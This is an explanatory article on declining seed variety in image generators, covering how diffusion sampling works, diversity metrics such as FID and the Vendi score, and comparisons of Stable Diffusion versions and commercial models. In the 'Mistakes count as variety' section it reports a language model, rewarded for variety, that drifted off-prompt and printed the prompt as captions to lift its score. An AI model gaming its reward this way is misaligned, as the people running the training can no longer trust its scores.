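# Loss of variety in image generators: why different seeds now give similar pictures, from early Stable Diffusion to newer models

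## How a random seed becomes an image, and what losing variety means

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, and a random seed, a whole number that determines the random noise the picture starts from. Someone who likes the prompt but not the picture can change only the seed and get another attempt. A typical interface shows four such attempts at once. Seed variance is how much the pictures for one prompt differ when only the seed changes. It was large in the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models that began in 2022, but it is small in many later models.

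Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, ran the same prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 with seed 50 and with seed 23. Each prompt asked for two objects of a given kind in a given setting. With seed 50, the objects tended to stand side by side on a diagonal through the centre, with space around them. With seed 23, they often shrank into very small areas or failed to appear properly. Seed 50 gave 14 correct pictures out of 16, while seed 23 gave only 3.

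Newer models often produce similar pictures from different seeds. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two fast models from 2023 and 2024, and got strikingly similar cats from one seed to the next. Over a standard set of prompts, four pictures made with four random seeds scored only about two on a measure that estimates the effective number of different images in a set. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) describe the problem as common beyond fast models, among recent models built on large transformers, the network design behind language models.

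### From noise to picture

Most of these models use latent diffusion. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) split the work between two parts. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and whose decoder turns such a grid back into a picture. With a shrinking factor of eight, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The second part is a network that generates the latent, which takes far less computation than generating pixels directly.

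That second network learns by removing noise. Training takes the latent z₀ of a real picture and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As t rises, αₜ falls from near one to near zero, until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network is trained to predict ε from zₜ, t and an encoded caption, and the training loss is the squared error of its prediction. The caption enters through cross-attention, which lets each part of the grid draw on the words most relevant to it.

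Generation runs in the opposite direction. The seed starts a random number generator, which fills a grid with Gaussian noise, called the initial noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and the sampler (the procedure that applies these estimates) removes some of it. This repeats for perhaps 20 to 50 steps, and then the decoder produces the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant called rectified flow, in which the network learns a direction of travel between noise and picture, but the seed still determines the initial noise.

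Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that this is optional. In their general formula the next latent is

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · ε

where ε̂ is the network's noise estimate, ẑ₀ the clean latent which that estimate implies, and ε new random noise. Setting σₜ to zero deletes the last term. The sampler is then deterministic, and for a given model, prompt and settings the result depends on the initial noise alone. Song and colleagues also found that the same initial noise gave much the same picture in 20 steps as in 1,000, with only minor differences of detail.

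*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of what seeds do, describes a test in which researchers began a 40-step run with one seed and switched to another early, midway or late. The switch had no visible effect. They used the sampler of Song and colleagues, which guarantees this result in its deterministic setting because it adds no noise after the start. So if two seeds give nearly the same picture, the network is turning different starting noise into nearly the same image.

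Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducible by Seed?* that identical reruns reproduce a picture bit for bit, but the same prompt and seed can give a different picture on another graphics processor, or when the processor handles several requests together. This happens because rounding errors accumulate in a different order. The change was slight in Stable Diffusion XL, averaging 0.013 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which identical pictures score zero. It averaged about 0.3 in Emu3.5, which builds a picture token by token instead of by diffusion. Careful comparisons of seeds therefore keep the hardware and batch the same.

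The main layout of a picture forms early in the process, and later steps mostly fill in texture and edges. At every step, *CAST* (2026) computed the finished picture implied by the network's current estimate and scored how well it matched the prompt. The match rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the main layout was already visible. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) looked inside the networks of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and found that the outlines of large objects were stable by 20 to 30% of the process, while fine detail was still missing. So if two seeds reach the same layout in these early steps, the final pictures will usually be two versions of the same composition.

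### What a seed controls

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* compared 1,024 seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and in SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. The researchers ran 22,512 prompts with every seed in each model, producing about 46 million pictures. They trained a classifier on 9,000 pictures per seed to identify the seed used for a picture. On new pictures, it was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL-Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

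The classifier's score is weaker evidence of variety than it seems. It was almost as high for SDXL-Turbo as for the older model, even though SDXL-Turbo's pictures for a single prompt look very alike. Evidently a seed can leave a trace that a classifier detects but a viewer would not notice. The researchers mapped which regions of a picture the classifier relied on, but could not interpret the result.

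Some seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.0 also tended to give greyscale pictures, or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt, and some in SDXL-Turbo tended to give a white sky. To test the effect on composition, the researchers combined 40 kinds of object with 22 modifiers, as in "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl", and measured the object's position, size and distance. With the seed fixed, these stayed much the same when the modifier changed. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) similarly found that changing the seed moved the latent about four times as far, by median squared error, as changing one style word in the prompt.

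Li and colleagues found that the seed influences layout in PixArt-α, an early transformer model, just as it does in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Objects tended to appear in different areas of the image for each of the eight seeds they mapped. So using a transformer does not by itself stop the seed from affecting layout.

If each seed tends to produce a particular style or composition, choosing seeds well should give more varied sets. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* tested this by picking one seed at random and then adding three more, each as different as possible in style or composition from those already in the set. It then averaged the similarity of every pair among the four pictures, where 1 means the same. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the similarity of composition fell from 0.97 with random seeds to 0.96 with selected ones. In SDXL-Turbo it stayed at 0.99. Selection made style slightly more varied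 in both models. Because the scores are so close to 1 and so coarsely rounded, they don't show how large the difference would look to a person. They do suggest that SDXL-Turbo's 1,024 seeds offered little variety of composition. The comparison can't establish whether fast sampling is the cause, because the two models also differ in size and training.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

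The usual name for this loss of variety, "mode collapse", comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which predate diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which the generator maps too many random inputs to the same output.

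*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains how a generator can lose variety. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator does best by turning every input into the one picture that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that picture, the generator switches to another, and the cycle can repeat without the generator ever covering the whole range of the data. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common, with pictures that share colours or textures or show the same dog from different angles.

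Ordinary diffusion training does not pit a generator against a discriminator, as GAN training does. The network has to predict the noise in every training picture, so neglecting a whole kind of picture raises its error. Rombach and colleagues therefore wrote that diffusion models do not exhibit mode collapse as GANs do. This is largely true of pretraining on broad data, but the adversarial distillation that produced SDXL-Turbo brings a discriminator back. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) also found prompts for which even Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives nearly the same picture with every seed. These prompts form a group clearly separate from normal ones, and the effect resembles the known tendency of diffusion models to reproduce some of their training pictures.

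People now use the term for something milder and more general than a generator with a single output. For example, the model card of *z image turbo sda*, an add-on for the fast model Z-Image-Turbo, labels the original model "Collapsed", although that model's pictures differ by an average LPIPS of 0.564, compared with 0.691 with the add-on. Both figures on the card are one developer's measurements.

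Harrington and colleagues give a better reason for caution with the term "mode collapse". They left SDXL-Turbo unchanged and adjusted only the initial noise to make the four pictures for each prompt more different while maintaining their quality. The effective number of distinct pictures rose from 2.0 to the maximum of 4.0. Part of that rise is to be expected, because the score and the adjustment used the same kind of image features, but a separate measure of perceptual distance also rose, from 0.262 to 0.457. FLUX.1 schnell gained less, going from 2.0 to 2.8 distinct pictures. The models could still produce the missing pictures, but ordinary random seeds seldom led to them. Mode collapse in this looser sense is a matter of degree, and means that the generator produces only a few of the kinds of picture that its training data would allow.

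### Three kinds of sameness

The complaint that newer models "all look the same" can mean different things. One is low seed variance, where ten requests for a cat, each with a different seed, return nearly the same cat. Another is a narrow default style, where a harbour, a kitchen and a portrait all come out in the same soft light. A model can have a very recognisable style and still rearrange the scene with every seed.

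*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that pictures from HiDream, FLUX.2, HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image are easy to match to whichever of the four models made them, and that machine-written captions of the pictures reveal stylistic tendencies particular to each model. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) report that newer models collapse to a narrow range centred on attractive pictures. However, they measure how much of the range of real photographs a model covers. Both a uniform style and low seed variance reduce that coverage, so the result doesn't separate the two.

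The range of people and places is another kind of variety. A model might change the camera angle and lighting with every seed and still draw the same sort of person whenever the prompt asks for a chef. *T-DIG* (2026) gathered comments from people who tried a system for varying Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures in chosen ways. One wanted the chef's race and gender to vary a lot and the outfit hardly at all, but could not control them separately. Another complained that the camera position never moved, and a third had hoped for different artistic styles but got different outfits. A single diversity score would not distinguish between these kinds of variety.

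A model's age does not reliably predict how much its images vary. In *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026), four pictograms of the New York skyline from Google's recent Nano Banana Pro varied far more in style, background and perspective than pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison is small, and the researchers had tuned the older model specifically to hold one style, but it shows that further training can make an early model's images uniform.

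### The models and their training

A few models appear often in the research. *From U-Nets to DiTs* (ICLR Blogposts) is the source for the months and sizes below, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues are the source for most of the dates given only as a year. A U-Net is a network that shrinks the latent grid and expands it again, with shortcuts that preserve detail. A transformer cuts the grid into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others.

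| Model | Release | Denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | U-Net, 0.9 billion parameters |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | June 2023 | U-Net, 2.6 billion |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | U-Net, distilled from SDXL |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | Transformer, 2 billion |
| FLUX.1 (dev and schnell) | August 2024 | Transformer, 12 billion |
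| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | Transformer |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Transformer, 20 billion |
| Z-Image | 2025 | Transformer |

Developers usually begin by pretraining a base model on a very large, mixed collection of captioned pictures. They may then fine-tune it on a much smaller set selected for quality. In reward training, the model generates pictures, a second model scores them for human preference or prompt following, and the training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Distillation trains a fast student model to do in about one to eight steps what its slower teacher does in many. Few models go through every stage, and the order varies. During generation, guidance pushes each step further towards the prompt, with a strength that the user or developer sets as the guidance scale.

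Every stage after pretraining steers the model toward some pictures over others, or makes it faster, and can reduce variety as a side effect. Li and colleagues found a small-scale example in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Using only the seeds that reliably produced the right number of objects made the model more accurate but, they note, left users with few seeds to choose from. They therefore fine-tuned the model on pictures from the reliable seeds, so that any seed would give results more like theirs. Accuracy on counting prompts rose from 37.5% to 48.5%, compared with 41.8% after the same fine-tuning on pictures from random seeds. To the extent that every seed now places objects as the reliable ones did, the gain in accuracy came from losing some of the model's layouts.

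## How variety between seeds is measured, and whether people agree with the measures

There are two common ways to measure how varied a generator's pictures are. A within-prompt measure compares pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. A whole-set measure pools pictures from thousands of prompts and compares the collection with real photographs. Only a within-prompt measure shows the effect of the seed. A model that ignored the seed would always draw the same picture for a given prompt, but a set with one picture for each of 30,000 different prompts could still closely match the range of real photographs.

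### Measures against real photographs

Several comparisons of older and newer models rely on whole-set measures. The first step in these measures is to pass each picture through a trained network, which turns it into a long list of numbers called its features. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Similar pictures get similar features, so the distance between two points indicates how different the pictures are.

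The best-known of these measures is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which uses features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It describes the real pictures by the mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ of their features, does the same for the generated ones (μ_g and Σ_g), and computes

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The first term grows when the average generated picture differs from the average real one, and the second grows when the two collections have different spreads. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A generator with the right spread whose average is off by one unit therefore gets an FID of 1. So does a generator with the right average whose spread is one unit too small. A poor FID can come from blurred pictures,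 a strong house style or a lack of variety, and the number doesn't show which.

Four other measures separate quality from variety. They use a ball around a picture's point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same collection, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5.

- **Precision** is the share of generated pictures that lie inside the ball of at least one real picture.
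- **Recall** is the share of real pictures that lie inside the ball of at least one generated picture.
- **Density** counts how many real pictures' balls contain each generated picture, averages the counts and divides by k. It can exceed 1.
- **Coverage** is the share of real pictures whose own ball contains at least one generated picture.

Precision and density measure quality, while recall and coverage measure variety. Density and coverage are less sensitive to outliers than precision and recall. If a generator makes a few pictures far from all its others, the balls around those pictures are huge and may contain many real photographs, which inflates recall. Coverage avoids this because it draws balls only around real photographs.

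### The average similarity of pairs

The simplest within-prompt measure compares every pair of pictures in a set. For m pictures x₁ to xₘ made from one prompt, the average pairwise similarity is

S = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) stands for the features of picture x, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. Four pictures make six pairs. Researchers then average S over many prompts. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a broad benchmark of image generators, reports 1 − S, so a higher score means more variety.

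The result depends on which network supplies the features:

- **LPIPS**, a distance instead of a similarity, compares a network's responses position by position, which makes it sensitive to texture and to objects that have moved. Its developers tuned it to human judgments of low-level distortions.
- **CLIP** learned to match pictures with captions, so it responds mainly to things a caption would mention and less to exact placement.
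- **DINO**, usually in its second version, learned from pictures without captions or labels. It responds to objects, their parts and their arrangement.
- **DreamSim** combines several networks and is tuned to human judgments of synthetic pictures that differ in higher-level ways, such as pose or layout.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, tested most of these measures on pictures that differed only in their seed. They showed people a reference picture and two others from the same prompt, and asked which of the two was more like the reference. They used 1,500 of these sets of three from each of SDXL, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and five people judged each set. DreamSim matched the majority choice in 75 to 78% of cases, CLIP in 72 to 76% and LPIPS in 69 to 72%. Comparing raw pixels was little better than chance for SDXL, at 55%. The task is hard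 for people too, since on average only about 80% of the judges sided with the majority.

### The Vendi score

An average similarity of 0.8 is hard to picture. The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different pictures. It starts from the matrix K, which holds the similarity of every picture in a set of n to every other, with ones on the diagonal. After dividing K by n, its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so they can be treated like shares of a whole. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

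V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the pictures are the same, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and V is 1. If every pair of different pictures has zero similarity, each of the n eigenvalues is 1/n and V is n.

If all pairs in a set of n pictures have the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and each of the others is (1 − s)/n. For four pictures with s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is about 0.588, and the score is the exponential of that, about 1.80, so the four pictures count as fewer than two different ones. With s = 0.3, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175, and the score is about 3.56.

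If every similarity stays at 0.8, the Vendi score still rises with the number of pictures. Ten pictures score about 2.38 and a hundred score about 4.09, which is above the maximum of 4 for a set of four. Vendi scores from sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly. *T-DIG* rescales the score V for n pictures to (V − 1)/(n − 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. This only partly solves the problem, because with every similarity at 0.8, four pictures get 0.27 and ten get 0.15.

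The Vendi score for the same pictures also depends on how similarity is calculated. Most studies use the cosine similarity between the pictures' features, but some use a function that falls as the squared distance between them grows, at a rate the researchers set.

Small sets of pictures can also hide differences in variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) applied a related entropy measure, which takes captions into account, to real photographs and to pictures generated from the same kind of captions. The photographs' score grew faster with sample size, which made the gap clearer. At 20,000 pictures, the photographs scored 40.5, SDXL 30.3, and PixArt-Σ, another open model, 25.3. *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures variety in generated pictures of different countries, tested sets of 10 to 250 images and found that its rankings became stable at about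 100. Studies of variety within a prompt commonly use four to ten pictures per prompt, so they need many prompts to give a reliable average.

### Asking people about one attribute at a time

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) found that people can't reliably judge which of two sets of pictures is more varied unless they know what kind of variety to look for. The test sets had known answers. For example, one set had roses in eight colours and another had eight kinds of flower, all red, so the roses were more varied in colour. Raters who weren't told which attribute to compare gave the intended answer only 30% of the time for sets of four pictures and 27% for sets of eight, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, accuracy reached 77.9%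 when raters also had to count the different colours, or other values, in each set before answering.

The main study used this counting method on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour or a chair and its style. A language model suggested the pairs, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. The concepts covered food and drink, nature, and human-made objects, but not people, so the study can't show whether a model keeps drawing the same sort of person.

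The study compared five generators: Google's Imagen 2.5, Imagen 3 and Muse 2.2, along with DALL-E 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1. Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Five raters judged each comparison between two models' sets. Including the pilot tests, 20 raters gave 24,591 judgments. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) above 0.8 for every pair of models.

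Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, as no other model was significantly more varied than either. DALL-E 3 was significantly more varied than Imagen 2.5 but not than any other model. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 ranked lowest, as neither was significantly more varied than any other model. Imagen 3 was therefore more varied than the older Imagen 2.5, which goes against the general trend. The extra variety didn't come from ignoring prompts, because Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all scored 0.959 on Gecko, an automatic measure of prompt following. That is close to the maximum of 1, though, so Gecko might miss small differences on such simple prompts.

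Albuquerque and colleagues then used the human ratings to check the Vendi score. Leaving out ties, the set with the higher score was also the one raters judged more varied about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% on the clearest quarter of comparisons, where raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. The choice of features made little difference overall, though features from the picture alone worked best on the clear cases. The score was a poor predictor of when people considered two sets equally varied.

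Some of the networks also took a question as input, which should have directed their features to the right attribute. But asking about the attribute gave no consistent advantage over asking an unrelated question about where the Eiffel Tower is, so the features evidently depended mostly on the picture.

An agreement rate of 65% is low for judging a single pair of sets. But across all 86 concepts, the Vendi score did not reverse any of the significant differences between models in the human ratings. It is therefore better for comparing models over many prompts than for deciding which of two small sets is more varied.

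### A measure that takes a named aspect

*DIMCIM* (2025) criticises the Vendi score and similar measures because they don't show whether images vary in ways that matter in the real world. It instead checks separately whether specific attributes vary when the prompt leaves them open, and whether the model can produce them when the prompt specifies them. Both checks rely on a list of attributes drawn up in advance.

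Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, developed TPIPS, which measures how similar two pictures are in any aspect a user describes in words, such as lighting or pose. To train it, the researchers showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out in a given aspect. They collected about a million answers on more than 24,000 triplets. To make the triplets, they had a language model vary the prompt, because changing only the seed often produced pictures that were too alike.

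Two people chosen at random gave the same answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. DreamSim, which can't take a particular aspect into account, matched a person's answer 50.5% of the time, and LPIPS did so 46.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that can be told which aspect to judge, reached 58.4%. TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the human figure. On the output of 17 image-editing and 3D programs that were not used in training, TPIPS still matched people's answers more often than the other measures did, but it was 10 points below the human figure.

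TPIPS doesn't separate aspects of an image perfectly. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare only the number of objects, it still rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two of anything else. It is also much slower than LPIPS or DreamSim.

*T-DIG* combined TPIPS with the Vendi score to measure variety in the aspect users had asked to vary. For sets of four pictures that differed only in their seed, the rescaled score was 0.12 for Qwen-Image and 0.14 for FLUX.2 klein, a fast distilled model, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 for two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Qwen-Image also scored lowest, and FLUX.2 klein second lowest, when variety was measured with DINO and DreamSim features. When people rated such sets for variety in the requested aspect, the models' average ratings were only 2.4 to 3.9 out of 10.

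### Mistakes count as variety

Within-prompt measures give a higher score for any difference between pictures, including unwanted ones. As Albuquerque and colleagues point out, a model could score highly by producing random noise, because no two noisy images are the same. Less extreme faults also raise the score, such as when one picture out of four has a mangled hand and another leaves out the dog that the prompt asked for.

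Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest variety of the 22 entries in *OneIG-Bench*, at 0.429, but the second-lowest score for prompt following. *OneIG-Bench* attributes the high variety largely to pictures that did not show what the prompt asked for. So part of the measured decline in variety since 2022 comes from newer models making fewer mistakes. *OneIG-Bench* recommends comparing variety only among models that follow prompts about equally well.

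*T-DIG* describes an experiment that shows how misleading a variety score can be. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite prompts for FLUX.2 klein, rewarding it only for variety, as measured with TPIPS. The variety score rose from 0.33 to 0.62, but the prompt-following score fell from 0.87 to 0.23 because most of the pictures no longer matched the original prompt. Penalising poor prompt following and overlong prompts made the pictures match again, but some rewritten prompts now had the original prompt printed as a caption inside the picture. This raised the prompt-following score but made the pictures worse according to a model of human preference, so the researchers had to add that model's score to the reward as well.

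### What the measures show for commercial generators

Commercial generators are harder to study than open models. A service may rewrite the prompt before generating the image, which adds variety unrelated to the seed. Tang and colleagues had to begin every DALL-E 3 prompt with an instruction not to change it.

Their study found that image generators, including commercial ones, already differed widely in variety by early 2024. They asked people to grade how alike two pictures were, and used the grades to set a threshold for "highly similar". They then generated 300 pictures for each of 50 prompts, and estimated how many it took before any two crossed the threshold. Imagen needed only 5 to 10 pictures, and DALL-E 3 needed 50 to 100, with SDXL close behind or level. Judging by eye, the researchers put this point somewhat later, and their summary gives 10 to 50 pictures for Imagen and 50 to 200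 for the other two. SDXL stayed more varied than Imagen at every guidance scale they tried.

*OneIG-Bench* tested six commercial generators in 2025. Variety in the table is 1 − S, with S computed from DreamSim features. Short prompts have fewer than 30 words and long ones more than 60.

| Generator | Variety, all prompts | Short prompts | Long prompts | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.151 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.851 |
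| Imagen 3 (Google) | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.153 | 0.843 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.149 | 0.857 |
| Recraft V3 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.810 |
| Seedream 3.0 (ByteDance) | 0.277 | 0.342 | 0.227 | 0.818 |
| Kolors 2.0 (Kuaishou) | 0.300 | 0.359 | 0.259 | 0.820 |

All six models follow prompts about equally well, so mistakes in following them are unlikely to explain much of the difference in variety. Kolors 2.0 is about twice as varied as GPT-4o, the least varied of all 22 entries, so a model can evidently follow prompts well without making pictures as uniform as GPT-4o's. Imagen 4 is slightly more varied than Imagen 3 overall, but only because of its results on the shorter prompts.

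Every generator in the table gives less varied pictures when prompts are long. Tang and colleagues had found the same tendency, with a rank correlation of 0.30 between the number of words in a prompt and the similarity of its pictures. They also found that concrete words give more uniform pictures than abstract ones, and that words with several meanings, such as "saw", give more varied pictures. Users would want some of this, since a detailed prompt leaves less open. But because variety depends on the prompt, two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same prompts.

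*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) tested three current generators by making ten pictures for each of 50 captions of real photographs. With DINO features, the average Vendi score, out of a possible ten, was 2.16 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, 3.25 for FLUX.2-flex from Black Forest Labs and 3.77 for Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5. On this measure, ten pictures from GPT Image 2 amount to little more than two different ones. CLIP features gave lower scores for FLUX.2-flex and MAI-Image-2.5 but the same order. These scores use a distance-based similarity instead of the cosine, and the test included no older model, so they can't show how much variety has been lost since 2022.

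Triaridis and colleagues also had a language model collect details that vary among real photographs, such as camera angle or breed of dog, and add a different selection to the prompt for each picture. The scores of all three generators rose to between 6.6 and 6.8 with DINO features. The generators can therefore draw a much wider range of pictures than they produce when only the seed changes, though this test doesn't measure the effect of the seed because the prompts differed.

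## Four versions of Stable Diffusion compared, from 1.5 to XL-Turbo

Stable Diffusion's developers released each version openly, so researchers can still run old and new ones on the same prompts. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. The team, based at Meta, wanted to know how well image generators could supply training pictures for other AI systems, which need pictures as varied as the real world. They argued that developers had mostly optimised for human preference, which a single attractive picture per prompt can satisfy.

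### Comparing models across their settings

The prompts were captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. To measure variety within a prompt, the team made ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions and compared every pair in each set of ten using DreamSim features. They also computed recall from one picture for each of 30,000 captions. They used deterministic samplers throughout.

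The team measured prompt following by having a language model turn each caption into questions, such as whether the picture contains a dog. A second model answered the questions for each picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. The team measured realism with precision and with the DreamSim similarity between each generated picture and the closest real photograph for its caption.

They repeated these measurements with guidance scales from 1.01 (almost no guidance) to 12.5. Higher guidance makes pictures match the prompt better but vary less. They also tried filtering, which means generating many pictures and keeping only the 10%, 20% or 50% that match the prompt best according to CLIP. XL-Turbo runs without guidance, so they could vary only the filtering for that version.

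Each combination of a model and its settings is a point on a chart whose axes might be prompt following and variety. One point beats another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point beats. Suppose combination A scores 70 for prompt following and 60 for variety, B scores 85 and 50, and C scores 85 and 40. A and B are both on the front, because A gives more variety and B follows prompts better. C is not, because B follows prompts equally well and gives more variety.

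This is fairer than comparing models at their default settings, where a model might look uniform only because its developer chose a high guidance scale. Giving every model the same guidance scale doesn't solve the problem, because the same number can affect models differently. In these tests, for instance, stronger guidance improved prompt following most in XL. At very strong guidance, distorted colours and broken shapes can also raise the Vendi score without adding meaningful variety, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), which ran versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL at the same six guidance scales.

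A Pareto front shows which model gave the most variety at each level of prompt following, regardless of the settings used, so it doesn't show how varied the pictures are at default settings.

### Older versions lead on variety

The table shows which versions reached the front when Astolfi and colleagues compared variety with prompt following or realism.

| Variety compared with | Measure of variety | Versions on the front |
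|---|---|---|
| Prompt following | Recall | 1.5, 2.1, XL |
| Prompt following | DreamSim, within a prompt | 1.5, 2.1, XL |
| Realism (precision) | Recall | 1.5, 2.1, XL-Turbo |
| Realism (DreamSim) | DreamSim, within a prompt | 1.5, 2.1, XL |

Version 1.5 reached the greatest variety within a prompt, and version 2.1 reached the highest recall. XL was best at following prompts, with at least 95% of questions answered correctly. In sample pictures of two planes over a bridge and of a dog with a Frisbee, colours and backgrounds varied less as picture quality improved.

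XL-Turbo had the highest precision, but its lead over version 2.1 was small and came with a steep drop in recall. With DreamSim features, XL-Turbo was much less varied than XL and also slightly less realistic, so its loss of variety appeared under both measures but its lead in realism did not. The team blamed the loss of variety on the adversarial training used to distil XL-Turbo from XL.

XL fell well short of the front for precision and recall. The team thinks this is probably because XL makes smooth pictures when used without its refiner, a second model that adds fine detail. The Inception features used to measure precision and recall are sensitive to such detail. XL and XL-Turbo dominated the front for realism and prompt following, which leaves out variety.

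The fronts showed no major change when the team repeated the analysis with the Vendi score, with density and coverage, and with CLIP as the measure of prompt following.

PerCo, a different kind of model, shows why the within-prompt measure is still needed. It compresses a real photograph into a very short code, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the picture from the code and a caption. Among the models that take a picture as input, PerCo had the highest recall because its reconstructions covered the range of the original photographs well. But it had the lowest variety within a prompt, because repeated reconstructions of one photograph look nearly the same.

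The comparison can't show why variety fell between version 2.1 and XL, because the two differ in both size and training, and the developers' methods for filtering the training data are mostly not public. Only the step from XL to XL-Turbo comes close to isolating one cause, since XL-Turbo is a distilled copy of XL.

### Variety at equal prompt following

*OneIG-Bench* pointed out that a model can look varied because it ignores the prompt. If this fully explained the variety of the early versions, they would no longer be more varied than XL once all the versions followed prompts equally well.

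The objection is partly right for the most extreme settings. Astolfi and colleagues found that pictures from the settings with the greatest variety tended to be noisy and sometimes had little to do with the prompt. Much of that variety would be useless to someone who wanted the scene in the caption.

In the middle of the front, however, where prompt following is intermediate, versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced the most varied pictures. XL could match their prompt-following scores there, but only with less variety, so the early versions' lead was not just a result of ignoring prompts. The early versions can't be compared with XL at the highest levels of prompt following, because neither reached XL's best score.

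The questions cover only what the caption mentions. A picture could show the dog and the Frisbee correctly but have a garbled background, and the garbling would count as variety. The comparison with realism makes this explanation less likely, because versions 1.5 and 2.1 were on the front there too, and again gave the most varied pictures at moderate levels of realism.

Filtering out the pictures that matched the prompt worst reduced variety in every model, so those pictures accounted for some of the variety. Filtering reduced variety less than stronger guidance did, but it also improved prompt following less.

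### Pictures of different parts of the world

COCO captions rarely include a scene's location. To test variety within regions, Astolfi and colleagues used GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. They combined 27 objects with the six regions to make 162 prompts, such as "a chair in Africa", and generated 180 pictures for each. This time they varied only the guidance scale, and they measured prompt following only by whether the object was present.

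Version 1.5, the oldest, was on the front for every region whenever the comparison included variety, and it produced the most varied images from a single prompt. But when the team compared realism with prompt following, using DreamSim features, XL-Turbo was the only model on the fronts for Europe and Southeast Asia.

With most versions, pictures of Africa scored worse than pictures of Europe or the Americas on both variety and prompt following. XL narrowed that gap, but XL-Turbo lost much of the improvement. The team also saw more stereotyped pictures of each region at the settings that gave better realism and prompt following.

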